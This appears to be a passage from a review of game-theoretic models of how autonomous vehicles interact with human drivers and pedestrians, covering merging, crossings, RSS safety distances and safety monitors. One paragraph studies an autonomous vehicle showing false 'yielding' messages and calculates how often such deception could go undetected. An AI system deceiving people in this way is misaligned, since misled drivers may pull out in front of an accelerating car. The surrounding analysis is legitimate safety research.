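*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) compared such a model with 990 merges by nine pairs of people in a simple driving simulator. Participants controlled only their speed, and neither had right of way. With risk thresholds fitted to each driver, the model produced 29 collisions, compared with 28 among the human pairs, and an average gap of 4.8 metres, compared with 4.5. It was less accurate about how the gap varied between pairs and starting conditions. Simulated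 drivers also sometimes misread each other and both braked until one stopped, which never happened with people. The results show that a model without utility-maximising drivers can work, but the study did not test whether it works better than a game fitted to the same merges.

In *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) chose five behaviours that researchers have observed when drivers meet pedestrians, then added psychological mechanisms to a simple model until it could reproduce all five.

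| Behaviour | What the model needed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian slows down before crossing in front of a yielding car | Payoffs half a second ahead |
| Pedestrian starts to cross before the car has stopped | Payoffs half a second ahead |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary and stops short | Long-term payoffs, and a driver who considers how the pedestrian will react |
| Driver speeds up to claim priority | The same, though the effect was weaker than in real drivers |
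| Pedestrian hesitates before crossing in front of a car that is not yielding | Noisy perception, in the version that also explains the other behaviours |

The model needs no separate signal to explain why drivers stop short. A driver who has decided to yield wants the pedestrian to cross soon so that the car can move on, and brakes harder because the driver expects this to make crossing more attractive to the pedestrian. This mechanism is game-theoretic, and Markkula and colleagues count behavioural game theory among the parts their model needs. Their results are therefore evidence against games with very short-term payoffs, but not against games in general.

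Game modellers have responded by adding communication. In *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (2024), one player knows its own intent and the others have to estimate it. That player plans both its movements and its effect on the others' beliefs, so a merging driver may accelerate harder than necessary to make the merge obvious. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games for Mutual Learning* (2025) reports 300 simulated intersection games between two players who did not know each other's costs. When the players also moved in ways that communicated their intent, none of the games ended in a collision.

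An AV could also use an external display. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) models this as a signalling game, which is a Stackelberg game with an added stage where the AV discloses information. The AV can use either a true or a false message to get the outcome it wants. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) instead has the AV commit publicly to a rule for which signal it gives with each intent. The paper calls the assumption that humans are perfectly rational fragile and adds a measure of how much people trust the signal.

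The right-turn matrix can be used to calculate how reliable a "yielding" display must be for drivers to act on it. Suppose the AV slows down in half of all encounters and speeds up in the rest. It displays "yielding" whenever it slows down and also in a fraction x of the encounters in which it speeds up. When a driver sees the display, the probability that the AV is slowing down is 1/(1 + x). Proceeding is better than a rolling stop only if that probability exceeds about 85%, so drivers should act on the display only if x is below about 18%. An AV that misled drivers less often than this would still be believed, and each false message would lead a driver to pull out in front of an accelerating car.

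*Pride and Prejudice* (2026) notes that bargaining games, another way to model communication, require vehicles to exchange information about their states and controls, which is too much to expect without a data link. Any signal, including movement, also works only if the other person is looking. Siebinga and colleagues accept that game theory can suit controlling an AV, where the aim is a safe and efficient action, even if it describes people poorly.

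### Pedestrians as players

The Waterloo model includes pedestrians only as a term in the drivers' utility, so they cannot wave a car on, hurry across or step back, and a driver cannot influence them by braking early. Many vehicle models omit pedestrians. Khakpour and colleagues, for example, leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work.

Making a pedestrian a player is straightforward in principle. *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces* (2021) uses a matrix in which the driver has two actions and the pedestrian has three. The pedestrian's third action is to walk around the back of the car, which resolves the conflict without either having to stop. Finding payoffs and a solution concept that match how people behave is harder.

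Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* by connecting a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a virtual road. Thirty-two driver-pedestrian pairs each had 40 encounters, half at zebra crossings, where the pedestrian had priority, and half at unmarked crossings. The researchers combined two sets of payoffs with two ways of solving the game. One was a mixed Nash equilibrium. In the other, each player repeatedly revises the value of going or waiting based on what the other seems likely to do, then chooses with some randomness.

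The best model used the new payoffs and the gradual revision of values, and its error was 70% lower than the baseline's at zebra crossings and 67% lower at unmarked ones. The baseline had different payoffs as well as a different solution concept, so these figures overstate the effect of abandoning Nash equilibrium. But the solution concept clearly mattered, because the new payoffs gave the worst results at unmarked crossings when the researchers solved the game with the mixed equilibrium. The second-best model was a statistical formula that used no game theory and was based mainly on the time gap and the pedestrian's waiting time.

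Kalantari and colleagues conclude that road users do not follow the Nash equilibrium, but their evidence concerns only the mixed equilibrium. In that equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent. Awkwardly, this means that making crossing more dangerous for pedestrians changes how often drivers yield but not how pedestrians behave. Many participants also did not mix. Nine of the 32 pedestrians went first in every encounter at the zebra crossing, and three never went first at the unmarked one. A pure equilibrium chosen by right of way might describe these people well, but the study did not test one.

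### Choosing which road users to include

Even a game that includes only manoeuvres soon becomes too large as players join. If six road users each have nine manoeuvres, there are 531,441 combinations. An AV could instead play a separate two-player game with each of the other five, which requires only 405 combinations in total, and then choose the most cautious of the five resulting manoeuvres.

Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that two-player games make the AV too cautious because they ignore how the other road users affect one another. A car that would otherwise cross the AV's path may have to wait for somebody else. The AV may then yield to that car unnecessarily, and if every AV does the same, nobody moves.

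They propose selecting players with an interaction graph. The first level contains the AV's direct neighbours, the road users whose paths cross its own within the intersection. The second level contains those whose paths cross a direct neighbour's, and so on. The AV includes as many complete levels as it has time to compute. In their example, a pedestrian and a car cross the AV's path, two more road users cross that car's path, and another affects only those two. If the AV can solve a game with at most five players, including itself, it leaves out that last road user. "Hierarchical" here refers to these levels of neighbours, not to manoeuvres and trajectories.

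Findings from Khakpour and colleagues support this kind of selection. Their game outperformed models without strategic interaction mainly for vehicles that interacted, so an AV may lose little by leaving distant vehicles out.

Liu and colleagues also merge road users with parallel paths, such as pedestrians on one crosswalk, into a single player. The member whose arrival time at the conflict point is closest to the AV's represents the group. They expect an AV that is safe with respect to this person to be safe with respect to everyone in the group, but this does not always hold. If the AV would arrive in 2 seconds and two pedestrians in 1 and 2.2 seconds, the second pedestrian represents the group. If the AV then speeds up to pass ahead of that person, it arrives at about the same time as the first pedestrian.

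### Safety limits outside the game

The solution to a game can be unsafe if it rests on wrong assumptions about who is playing or how they will act. The planner by Liu and colleagues therefore removes actions that break strict rules, such as driving through a red light, before it solves the game. It then checks whether the chosen action is safe. If not, the AV yields instead of following the Nash equilibrium.

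One widely used basis for such a check is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* introduced. For two cars in the same lane, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at up to a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b or more, while the front car brakes at up to B.

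*ScenePilot* (2026) explains that there should be no accidents if all vehicles comply with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), but that its distances are intentionally conservative. Suppose every car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour. Suppose also that a following car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared before it responds and then brakes at 4 or more, while the car ahead may brake at up to 8. A human driver who responds in 1 second needs a gap of 35 metres, and an AV that responds in 0.3 seconds needs 19. To merge between two human drivers, the AV therefore needs about 58 metres, including its own length, but drivers who keep two seconds apart leave only 28. An AV that strictly follows these distances cannot merge unless somebody makes room.

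*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that at intersections and roundabouts, the RSS check has to consider the paths of other vehicles as well as distances along the lane. The promise of accident-free traffic also depends on everyone complying, and a driver who has not seen the AV may fail to comply.

A reachability check does not assume that others will behave responsibly. It finds every situation in which the worst physically possible human action could cause a collision, even if the AV steered and braked as well as it could. The AV follows its planner until it reaches the edge of this unsafe set, and then the safety monitor takes over. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, point out that such monitors intervene too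 often because they treat a driver who is making room as if that driver might suddenly try to cause a collision.

Their monitor uses a game to decide which human actions it can ignore:

1. Predict the human's trajectories in a Stackelberg game, once with the human as leader and once as follower.
2. Compare the predictions with the human's recent movements, and update the probability of each role and of each level of precision.
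3. Discard trajectories that are now very unlikely, and find the strongest acceleration, braking and steering among the rest.
4. Calculate the unsafe set again, protecting only against actions within those limits.

Suppose a car is approaching at 10 metres per second and could brake at 8 metres per second squared or accelerate at 3. In two seconds it could be anywhere along a 20-metre stretch of road. If the monitor estimates with high confidence that the driver is yielding and will brake at between 1 and 4, the stretch shrinks to 6 metres. If the driver's behaviour then fits neither role, the estimated precision falls, all trajectories become about equally likely, and the monitor returns to the worst case. Tian and colleagues report that this monitor was less conservative than traditional ones on recorded traffic.

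The AV loses the worst-case guarantee whenever it relies on the model. The model can also predict a driver's movements correctly while misidentifying the reason for them. A driver who slows down to look for a house number behaves like a follower, so the monitor lets the AV be less cautious just before that driver, who hasn't noticed the AV, accelerates again. The method also assumes that the AV can accurately sense the human at all times, which excludes hidden road users.

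### Safe at every moment, unsafe as a strategy

A rule that checks distances at each instant can miss the danger in a plan. An AV that follows a truck through a left turn may keep a safe distance from the truck and every other vehicle it can see. The check detects no danger until the truck moves aside and an oncoming car appears, which may be too late. The AV made its mistake several seconds earlier, when it decided to follow the truck.

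The fallback action can also become unsafe. Yielding is a good fallback while the AV waits at the line, but if the check overrides the game when the AV is halfway across the oncoming lane, stopping leaves it in the path of the next car. The planner therefore has to check, before the AV enters the lane, that the AV can either finish the turn or stop somewhere safe, even if a road user left out of the game appears.

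One way to account for hidden road users is to assume that a car is just out of sight. Suppose the AV needs four seconds to complete a turn and oncoming cars travel at up to 14 metres per second. It then needs a clear view of at least 56 metres. If it can see only 30 metres, a hidden car could reach it in just over two seconds, so it has to wait or creep forward for a better view, stopping short of the oncoming lane. Kahn and colleagues note that planners of this kind can guarantee safety but are hard to tune, because they can easily become cautious enough to disrupt traffic.

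A safety limit imposed from outside the game can also conflict with it. In the experiment in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, the vehicle's standard software would have treated a pedestrian as an obstacle and avoided a collision, removing the small threat that the game relies on. The researchers therefore deleted pedestrians from the depth images this software used and relied on the passenger's emergency switch instead. They describe the deletion as a severe safety risk that only the switch made acceptable.
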